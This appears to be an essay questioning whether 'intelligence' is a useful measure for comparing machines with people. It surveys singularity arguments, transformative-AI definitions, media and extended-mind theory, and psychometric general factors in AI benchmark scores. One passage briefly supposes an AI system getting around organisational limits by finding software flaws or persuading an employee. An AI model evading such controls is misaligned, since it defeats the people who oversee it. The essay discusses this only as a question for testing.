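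### Doubts that remain after the substitution

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and the ability to design machines. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by noting that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing produced a computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

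The example still fails if we replace "intelligence" with "design ability". It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, when there were still many easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that gains would stay proportionate over many generations.

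Thorstad gives five reasons to expect that they wouldn't:

- Sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow component can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing, the program is still only ten times as fast.
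- Energy, capital and the laws of physics set limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains.

Neither Thorstad nor his opponents can say whether "intelligence" grows exponentially until they choose a scale for measuring it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, since a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

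Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and argues that anyone who concludes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent must explain what that means. The claim is easier to judge if it names a capacity, such as AI research, because hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times better at that.

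All five doubts are about an intelligence explosion. A machine could overtake every person at AI research and then improve slowly for a century, and it would still be true that machines had surpassed humans at AI research.

### Measuring the effect on the economy

Some writers define the change by its results and leave open what kind of machine causes it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a 2020 draft report, his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined it more exactly as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. An economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30 percent a year doubles in under three. Vinding says we don't seem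 to fear this kind of explosion in GDP.

Statisticians already measure economic growth, and they use prices as weights, so nobody has to decide how much poetry counts compared with plumbing. A system with strange gaps in its abilities qualifies if its effects are large enough, and so does a collection of narrow systems. But prices poorly reflect much of what people fear or hope for. An AI could help a small group seize permanent power, or kill a great many people, without first raising output. Cotra's condition about profitable use also means that actual growth figures can't settle whether a system qualifies, because somebody must estimate how fast the economy would have grown if people had adopted the software more widely.

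A defender of the word "intelligence" can say that growth comes too late to be a warning. To predict it, we have to look at what the machines can do. That is a good reason to measure abilities as well as effects, but it isn't a reason to combine the abilities in one word.

### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing range of services that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. An economy with such services could surpass people at nearly everything even if no single agent in it did. Specialized machines such as Kelly's fliers and lifters would then do together what Kelly doubts a single machine can.

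For each service we can ask what it costs, how its work compares with a professional's, and how much human help it needs. If services start to develop better services, we can see this in the falling amount of human labour in AI development, without measuring intelligence. A system that performs most of the services itself and decides which to use next is harder to describe this way. Defenders of the older picture can point out that today's leading models write programs, prove theorems and work as agents for long periods. Drexler's distinction still partly holds, because a model can do many tasks without having lasting goals of its own. But the distinction matters less if customers keep asking for agents with such goals.

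### Power and control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the important question is how much power AI systems have. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people gained theirs mainly through technology rather than through better brains. They see AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate species. Organisations can limit an AI system's power by restricting what it may do, whatever its abilities.

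We can inspect many of those limits, such as how much money the system may spend without approval, whether it can change its own permissions, and whether a person can stop it in time. These matter more to a bank's safety than the system's score on logic tests. But inspecting the limits doesn't show what the system could do if it tried to get around them. Someone who cares about intelligence will say that a restriction that holds against a weak system may fail against one that can find flaws in software or persuade an employee. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, emphasizes the tremendous changes that superintelligent AI may bring. Whether the limits would hold is a serious question, and answering it requires tests of particular abilities, such as hacking and deception.

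Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar idea to society as a whole. They chart views of AI on two axes, according to how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between new abilities and their effects. They take both seriously, and expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI does. Others expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The two sides could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how long hospitals or courts take to change their work after a new ability appears. If that delay shrinks sharply as models improve, it would favour those who expect the bottlenecks to disappear.

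Hanson had already proposed replacing intelligence with power in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He wrote that what matters is that our descendants may have more capacity than we do and different values, a conflict between generations that faster change makes worse. It hardly matters, in his view, whether they are machines or "biological meat", or whether their advantage comes from intelligence or physical strength. The person who reposted the reply objected that a computer virus could also be called our "descendant". The word can therefore hide a gap in an argument, as "intelligence" can, and Hanson has to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter.

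### A way of using what other people know

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans most directly reject the picture of large AI models as rival minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises an enormous amount of text. On this view, asking whether a language model is smarter than a person is a little like asking whether a library is smarter than a person.

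This comparison raises questions that social scientists know how to study, such as whether people who use the same model write more alike, who earns money from the text it learned from, and whose knowledge it leaves out. It is less useful for understanding systems that act for long periods without a person, or results that nobody had written down. Defenders of "intelligence" will point out that AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, which no library has done. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that markets also produce results that no participant knew in advance, so a new result doesn't have to come from a single mind. That is a fair answer about what kind of thing the model is, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend the next five years on a problem still needs to compare how well people and machines prove theorems.

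## The case for describing a change in perception and experience

Some writers think that comparing machines with people leaves out a more important change, in what people notice, believe and experience when they deal with the world through technology. A navigation app can change how much of the street its user notices without being more intelligent than the user. If this is the change that matters, we could describe it without settling what "intelligence" means.

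### What the critics of 2012 said

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion, including one by the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield. She later became known for this proposal, but her commentary is about what machines would lack, not how technology changes people. *The Singularity* (Greenfield, 2012) offers "reality checks" on Chalmers's philosophical arguments. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the guest editor's summary of the debate, reports that she denied that the brain is computational and considered consciousness crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. It also reports that she accepted that replacing the brain's neurons one by one was conceivable, but thought the idea meaningless in reality.

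Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information-processing. Each step still works if we equate intelligence with understanding, because a system that understood more than we do could build one that understood more still. This answers the charge that he left understanding out, but it doesn't make the comparison any clearer, since one person may understand grief better while another understands engines better. It also won't persuade someone who thinks that no computer could understand anything.

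Greenfield has made the proposal about people in other work. In 2011 she called for a debate on "mind change". *Debating Greenfield* (Neuroskeptic, 2011) quotes her neutral definition of the term as whether and how modern technologies may be changing the functional state of the brain, for good or bad. Her book *Mind Change* (2014) is gloomier. Todd Davies's review quotes her warnings that empathy could decline, that people might shape their identities for an audience, and that heavy use of search engines could make thinking more agile while reducing deep knowledge. These changes could happen even if no machine ever surpassed human intelligence.

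The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected to the idea that intelligence is inside a single brain or computer. According to Awret's summary of his commentary, Heylighen argued that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings and that nobody could simulate senses that evolution had refined for hundreds of millions of years. An AI confined to a virtual world would therefore be much less capable. He expected superhuman intelligence to arise only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "global brain".

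Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, engineers can supply them. They could put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment, which would take more computing power. That deals with the machine's missing body, but Heylighen also thought that only the whole network would become superhuman. If so, people would be part of what surpasses human intelligence, as they are in three of Vinge's four routes. Chalmers had allowed for something similar, since one of his ways of getting beyond human-level intelligence was to leave the brain as it is and rapidly improve what surrounds it.

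### A mind that doesn't divide subject from object

In the same symposium, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan asked how a machine's experience might differ from ours. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012), named after the Zen word for awakening, borrows Chalmers's term "AI+" but tries to rely less on a scale of intelligence. Shanahan counts a machine as AI+ only if making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous would not be enough to produce it.

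The human limitation he has in mind is the habit of dividing the world into a self that experiences and objects outside it. He describes four conditions of mind:

- A non-reflective creature, such as an infant, can't distinguish how things seem from how they are.
- A pre-reflective one can, so it can test its beliefs and discover mistakes.
- A reflective one goes on to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything it perceives is an illusion. It concludes that only its own thinking is certain, and then can't explain how this inner self relates to the physical world.
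- A post-reflective one has struggled with that puzzle and given it up, because it no longer treats the self as a thing apart.

Shanahan thinks hardly any people reach the last condition, because evolution built concern for our own survival into the way we think. A machine needn't have that concern built in. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell about creatures that regularly split in two and merge, passing on their memories. They could still investigate the world together if they stayed whole long enough between these events to finish a line of thought, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. They would more naturally say "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think, I am". Software is easier to copy, split and join than animals are, so a society of AIs might live like this.

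A post-reflective AI might have no desire to build successors, in which case an intelligence explosion would stop. Shanahan adds that becoming post-reflective isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, so a human-level AI might do it while a far more capable one might not. He is therefore describing a large difference between minds, one that test scores wouldn't show.

Shanahan still does some ranking, though, since he argues that these conditions form the only path through the space of possible minds and that the last is superior. Chalmers remarked that Shanahan's superintelligent beings seem to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan likes best, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists. A post-reflective machine would also be hard to recognise. Shanahan concedes that silence about metaphysics is equally typical of young children and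 of adults with no interest in philosophy. Developers could train a language model never to say "I", and its answers wouldn't show whether it had overcome the idea of a self or never had one.

### Media and the senses

The older versions of the proposal are about people. In the best known, *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan argued that "the medium is the message", meaning that a technology matters through the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings to human life, whatever people use it for. Railways created new kinds of cities, work and leisure in both hot and cold countries, whatever freight they carried. Electric light likewise changes human life whether people use it for brain surgery or night baseball.

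McLuhan placed the effects of technologies below the level of opinion. The Estate of Marshall McLuhan's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* quotes him as saying that they "alter sense ratios or patterns of perception", steadily and without resistance. A sense ratio is the balance among the senses. Print, for example, favours the eye over the ear. He expected the last extension of human beings to be "the technological simulation of consciousness", in which the process of knowing would extend to the whole of society.

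Someone applying McLuhan's approach to a chatbot would focus less on whether a given answer is right than on the fact that people who used to compare several sources now get one finished reply. That change is useful to notice, but the content matters too, because a wrong dose can kill a patient however the advice arrives. McLuhan ridiculed the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff for saying that the value of a technology depends on how people use it, and replied that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. But unlike smallpox, most technologies can be used for good or harm, as when the same printing press produces a medical textbook or a quack's pamphlet.

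His evidence is also difficult to test. Drawing on Alexis de Tocqueville, he says print made the French alike enough for the Revolution. England had print too, and he argues that it had no similar revolution because its oral traditions in common law and Parliament were strong. He may be right, but without some measure of how strong print and oral tradition were in each country, the theory could fit almost any history.

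Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, started from what users told her. Turkle's *Whither Psychoanalysis in Computer Culture?* distinguishes the computer "that does things for us", which interests designers, from the computer that does things to us, including our ways of seeing the world and our relationships. Designers saw handheld organisers as help with a complicated life, while users felt they were extensions of themselves. In *The Second Self*, first published in 1984, Turkle (2005) holds that technology brings changes "not only in what we do but in how we think". Users' accounts are good evidence of how a device feels to them, but weaker evidence of changes that, as McLuhan thought, happen without anyone noticing.

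### A walk with a phone

A technology mediates when it stands between people and the world and shapes what they perceive. The American philosopher Don Ihde described mediation in more detail by distinguishing four relations between people and technology. Suppose Maya is walking to a friend's flat in a district she doesn't know, with an AI assistant on her phone.

| Relation | What happens on the walk | Where Maya's attention is |
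|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | She zooms in with the camera to read a distant street sign | On the sign, which she sees through the phone |
| Hermeneutic | She follows a line on the map | On the screen, which she has to interpret |
| Alterity | She asks the assistant whether the area is safe and argues with its answer | On the assistant, which she treats as a conversation partner |
| Background | The phone decides which messages and cafés to show her | Elsewhere |

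Ihde also held that mediation strengthens some parts of experience and weakens others. The zoom brings the sign closer but cuts out the rest of the street. The line on the map shows Maya where to turn, but she may never learn about the market one street away. With a paper map, she would also have to interpret what she saw, and she would have to work out where she was on it.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed this into the view that technologies help shape both people and the world they encounter. In one of his examples, an ultrasound scan presents a fetus as a possible patient and makes the expectant parents decision-makers. Similarly, if the assistant calls the district unsafe, nothing in the district has changed, but the streets become a place to avoid and Maya becomes someone taking a risk.

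None of this requires deciding whether the phone is smarter than Maya. But sorting experiences into these categories doesn't tell us how large an effect is or what direction it will take. Ihde's school accepts that people can come to use the same device in several different ways, which *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* lists as "multistability". A courier who rides through the district every day might know the market well and use the map only to check for closed roads.

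### Where a person's mind ends

A related theory counts some technology as part of the mind. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, whose memory is impaired, looks it up in a notebook. As *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* explains, Clark and Chalmers credit both with a standing belief about where the museum is. *Extended active inference* quotes the principle behind this, which is that if part of the world does something we would call thinking "were it done in the head", then it is part of the thinking.

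Clark has since applied the idea to AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that humans are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems, made from biological and non-biological parts. On this view, it is partly wrong to describe people and machines as competitors, because some of the machines may be part of people's own thinking systems.

The extended mind theory counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but how far this applies to a language model is disputable. Otto always carries the notebook, relies on it without hesitation and wrote the entries himself. A language model serves millions of strangers, and the company that runs it can change it overnight. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, set out a common distinction between an enhancement, which alters how a person functions, and a mere tool. A calculator gives us the right answer without improving our mathematics,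 because it does the work for us. They use "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves someone's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it is also an enhancement. The extended mind theory challenges the distinction between enhancements and tools, but the distinction is still useful in practice. If the person is no better than before once the device is taken away, the improvement belonged to the person and the device together.

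Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that working with generative AI fits neither the picture of a person directing their own creation from within nor the usual account of an extended mind. They call this way of working "midtended cognition". Suppose a writer begins a sentence, the program proposes three endings, and the writer chooses one they would never have thought of. The writer did not intend that ending before choosing it, which is hard to say of an address in Otto's notebook.

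In *Resisting Reduction* (2017), Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, proposes that people build AI on the model of ecosystems, which flourish and regulate themselves through many kinds of feedback and don't grow exponentially towards one goal. In a later article, he called belief in the singularity "a religion" created mostly by people who had solved hard problems by computation. His alternative, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (2019), is to consider "the system that integrates humans and machines" and call it extended intelligence.

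This changes what is being compared without defining "intelligence". If the word is too vague for comparing a person with a machine, it is also too vague for comparing a hospital that uses AI with one that doesn't. Ito's advice may still be good, since designers can aim for responsible and robust systems without ranking minds.

*GPT is all you need* (2025) goes further and proposes "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI in which human minds are "irreplaceable components". We can test whether they are irreplaceable by removing the people and seeing whether the results get worse. Combining people and AI doesn't always improve on what either does alone. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a study of 140 radiologists in which AI assistance improved the performance of some and worsened that of others.

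### Is "experience" any clearer?

Anyone who rejects "intelligence" for being vague has no reason to prefer "perception" or "experience". "Experience" is at least as ambiguous, since it can mean conscious feeling, the events someone lives through, or skill gained through years of practice. "Perception" can mean seeing and hearing or, as in "public perception", having an opinion. Both words also cover several things that can change separately. Someone's attention may get worse while their hearing stays the same and their knowledge of distant events improves. Conscious feeling also raises the question of what consciousness is, which Shanahan thinks no data could resolve for a mind like ours.

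A defender can answer that the proposal needs a simpler comparison. The claim that machines surpass people puts two very different kinds of thing on one scale. To test whether a technology has changed Maya's attention, researchers can run experiments that compare people with people, either before and after they use the device or with and without it. We also need weights only to say that her experience has become better or worse overall, not to establish that something has changed.

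Describing a change in experience has this advantage, but the description can be too broad to be useful. Almost every technology changes somebody's experience in some respect, so "AI will change how we experience the world" is very likely to be true and tells us little. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to specify the change, who it affects and roughly how large it is. "Students who let a chatbot summarise their reading will remember half as much a month later" is more informative because it could turn out to be false.

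Earlier media raised the same worries. McCredie (2015), in *Rewiring brains*, recalls Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory and give people information without wisdom. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* notes similar concern about calculators, search engines and social media. This history is a reason to doubt that AI will ruin our minds, but it doesn't show that the earlier changes were imaginary. Socrates could have been right that readers would memorise less, even if writing was worth that loss.

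This history makes it harder to say what is new about AI. Railways and electric light, two of McLuhan's examples, changed perception without doing anything we would call thinking. If AI changes perception more, or differently, that is probably because of what it can do, such as answer any question in fluent sentences or finish someone else's sentences. An account of how AI mediates experience would then still have to describe its abilities.

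### What machines do by themselves

The proposal's most serious gap is that it barely covers machines working without people. *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* quotes Verbeek and Robert Rosenberger's statement that their approach always takes "human-technology relations as its starting point". Suppose an AI system chooses a scientific question, designs the experiment, runs it with laboratory robots and interprets the result overnight. There is hardly any human experience to describe until somebody reads the report in the morning, even though the most important event may already have happened.

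Defenders can reply that the results will reach people eventually, and that how they arrive matters. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* expects such systems to explore hypotheses inaccessible to human reasoning. It compares the outcome to Magnus Carlsen's use of ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program whose style of play is very successful but opaque. A person can benefit from the moves without fully understanding why they work. A science that people could use but not understand would greatly change human experience, and the machine's test scores wouldn't measure that change.

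Another reply is that no machine works alone. *Instrumental succession* (2026) argues that language models are built from human thought, and that their development is better seen as an early stage of a merger between biological and digital cognition than as the arrival of an alien intelligence. It adds that a small number of powerful people and organisations are setting the terms of this merger, often without adequate deliberation. That is a concern on any view of intelligence. But learning from other people's work doesn't make someone's achievements collective in the sense this reply requires. A mathematician who learned from books still proved the theorem, and we can ask whether a program trained on the same books would have proved it sooner.

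### Two questions, with one point of conflict

If a laboratory built a machine better than anyone at mathematics and kept it secret, machines would have surpassed people in that field, but almost nobody's life would feel different. A simple program that orders news stories by how many people click on them may be worse than a child at everything else and still change what millions of people believe is going on in the world. Whether machines surpass human intelligence and whether they change people's perception and experience are therefore, in most cases, separate questions.

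They can still compete for attention. In the 2012 symposium, Dennett thought our dependence on the Internet was more important to discuss than the singularity. Chalmers answered that a topic doesn't become unimportant because another is more important. He wrote that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which leaves thousands free to think about the Internet.

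The two descriptions conflict if someone claims, as Heylighen does, that superhuman intelligence can arise only in networks that include people. That claim is a forecast about what machines can't do alone, and every hard problem that an AI system solves with little human help counts against it. McLuhan, Ihde and Verbeek make no such forecast, so nothing a machine achieves by itself would refute them.

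The choice of description also affects what people think to measure. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* observes that readers ask about tissue compatibility when research is described in the language of cyborgs, but judge research on "joint cognition" by coordination and recovery from errors. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program because it is "smarter than doctors" will probably check how often the program is right without a doctor. It may not think to check how often doctors are right when they use the program, or whether after a year they still notice tumours it misses.

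## Whether abilities rise together in people and in machines

Scott Alexander's defence of the word "intelligence" depends on abilities rising together, but his only evidence from people was the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT. If abilities don't rise together, the word misleads people into expecting that a program that reads scans well will also explain them well. Psychologists have studied such correlations in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now look for them in machines.

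### Mental tests and g

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

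Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain such correlations. Suppose people take several tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A single hidden quantity would produce this pattern if it correlated with each test at about 0.71 and the tests had nothing else in common, because two tests would then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The hidden quantity would also explain about half of each test's variance, or spread in scores, because that share is the square of its correlation with the test.

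Psychologists call this quantity the general factor, or g, which is unrelated to the capacity that Chalmers called G. Ilić and Gignac report that g typically explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance in human scores, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60 percent. The measure is stable, since different sets of tests give values of g that correlate at more than 0.95. It also helps predict how people do at school and at work. But about half the variance remains unexplained, so two people with the same g can still differ a great deal at spatial puzzles.

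Researchers disagree about what causes the correlations. Spearman thought that g was a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen attributed it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that no common cause was necessary. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a g that explains half the variance, although there is no general ability. The statistician Cosma Shalizi has similarly argued that a general factor will appear in any set of tests that all correlate positively, whatever the reason.

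Two newer theories also explain the correlations between abilities without a single cause. According to the mutualism theory of Han van der Maas and colleagues, abilities that start out unrelated come to correlate because they help one another grow. For instance, a child who reads well learns more from a maths book. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory holds that many tests draw on some of the same processes, such as those that keep our attention on a task.

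The cause of the correlations matters for Robin Hanson's question of whether intelligence has a "knob" that somebody could turn. Mental energy might be such a knob, but Thomson's 100 processes would each have to be improved separately. The correlations alone are enough for everyday use of the word "intelligence", since an employer can expect an applicant who reasons well to learn quickly without knowing why the two abilities go together.

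### Differences within a group and between groups

The g found among people describes how they differ. It leaves out abilities they all share, because a test that everyone passes can't correlate with anything. Nearly every adult knows that a cup behind a curtain still exists, so this knowledge adds nothing to g, but a household robot without it would be useless.

A strong general factor within one group does not mean that a single scale can compare that group with another. Suppose three AI models score 60, 70 and 80 in language and 20, 30 and 40 in planning, while a typical person scores 50 in both. The two abilities correlate perfectly among the models, yet the best model scores 30 points above the person in language and 10 points below in planning.

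Real models show a similar pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several AI systems and finds that the systems differ mainly in their overall level of ability, with similar relative strengths and weaknesses. General knowledge, language and social understanding are among their strongest abilities. Among their weakest are planning and the ability to track objects that are out of sight. A factor analysis of these systems alone could find a strong general factor and miss the weaknesses they share.

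Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have also found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer. These findings show that some dogs are better than other dogs at many tasks, but they don't give us a scale for ranking dogs against deer.

A general factor also doesn't indicate how strong the abilities are. Gignac and Szodorai proposed using "AGI" for the tendency of AI abilities to rise together, rather than for human-level performance. By that definition, a group of very weak models could have AGI if the models that did better on one task also tended to do better on others.

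### One large factor in AI scores

To repeat the analysis for machines, researchers treat each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) as a test. Early results conflicted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models in 2023, the largest of which explained 33 percent of the tests' shared variance. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models and found a strong general factor, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Their tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure.

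Most later studies also found one dominant dimension. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports one that explains nearly 80 percent of the variation. Epoch AI found one in its own collection of results, described in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports one across ten widely used benchmarks, and Krakauer found one when comparing a few major models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 percent of the possible scores existed, so they calculated the shares of variance for smaller groups of models that had all taken the same tests.

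| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues, and it counts only the variance the tests share. The other three studies used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It gives higher figures when there are few tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 60 percent of the variance with five tests but about 51 percent with forty. A high figure from six models is also less impressive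 than it looks, because six models can differ in at most five independent ways, however many tests they take.

Predicting missing scores gives better evidence. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores and tried to recover them from the rest. Using a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict its other public scores with a median error of about four points. Their predictions were most accurate when they used two underlying dimensions. One ran from weak models to strong ones, and higher scores on all 133 benchmarks counted towards the strong end. The other ran from coding and long documents towards one end to competition mathematics and web searches towards the other.

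Epoch AI's second component likewise separated kinds of task, and a colleague of the analyst recognised it as "Claude". Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general level suggested on tasks that involved acting on a computer, and worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that recent versions kept the lead in software, while the gap in mathematics might be narrowing.

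Even when there is a strong general factor, we can't always tell which leading model is best. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and found several factors, including one for resisting common misconceptions. For each factor, any of the five models with the highest estimates could have ranked first, and many of them could have ranked dozens or even hundreds of places lower. As with "tall", comparisons are clear when the test-takers are far apart.

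### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models take all the same tests, and the strongest models soon get nearly full marks on old ones. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

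Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores change with capability.
- e is a constant, about 2.718.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on the benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 72 percent on the one with a slope of 0.21.

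A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Suppose a model from 2023 and one from 2024 took an easy test, and the 2024 model and one from 2026 took a harder test. The 2024 model's two scores give an idea of how much harder the second test is, so we can compare the other two models even though they have no test in common. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

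Because each model has only one value for C, the formula gives a more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark and treats any exception as noise. The index is therefore built on the assumption that there is a general dimension. Epoch AI reports that the predicted scores match the real ones very well, which is some evidence for that assumption. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

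Epoch AI also considers a ten-point gain, in theory, equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as the size of an IQ point does. The objection matters if someone uses the index to show that progress is speeding up, but not if they only want to know which of two models ranks higher.

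"Difficulty" here means difficulty for AI models, and people find different things hard. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the scale in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), four abilities per test-taker predicted the scores much better than one. This is because people tend to do well on abstract puzzles and badly on specialist science, while many models do the opposite. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, so the lab had to add assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Still, the result is what we would expect if models share a profile of abilities that differs from ours.

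### Why AI scores may rise together

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as human test scores fit both Spearman's theory and Thomson's. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

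One reason to be careful with the correlations is that newer models usually have more computing power and training data, so any two abilities that improved over the same years will correlate across the models of those years. In Krakauer's data, release dates accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in each test. When Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so most of the general dimension remained.

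Model size is harder to rule out as a reason that models' abilities rise together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general score and its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues studied more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and found a close link between size and the general factor, even after allowing for who submitted a model and how they had tuned it. If making a model larger improves many abilities, size is a real common cause. But people choose a model's size when they build it, and the effect of that choice doesn't show that the model has a single ability behind all its results.

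Hardy and colleagues also found signs that some abilities trade off. Several kinds of tuning were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on a test of looser, story-based reasoning, so developers who tune for one may be making the other worse.

Many entries on public leaderboards are near-copies of the same few models, so thousands of entries may provide much less independent evidence than thousands of distinct models would. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 for this reason. They got very similar results from two larger samples with more near-copies, so duplication probably doesn't explain their general factor.

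Developers also optimise for the same tests. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) warn in *Machine Psychometrics* that a benchmark may then come to measure familiarity with the benchmark itself. If every company trains its models for the same twenty benchmarks, all twenty scores will rise together, and we will learn little about tasks that nobody trained for.

AI tests are often longer than human ones, which reduces random error and so raises the correlations between tests. This explains only part of the difference between machines and people. Among Ilić and Gignac's six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human range.

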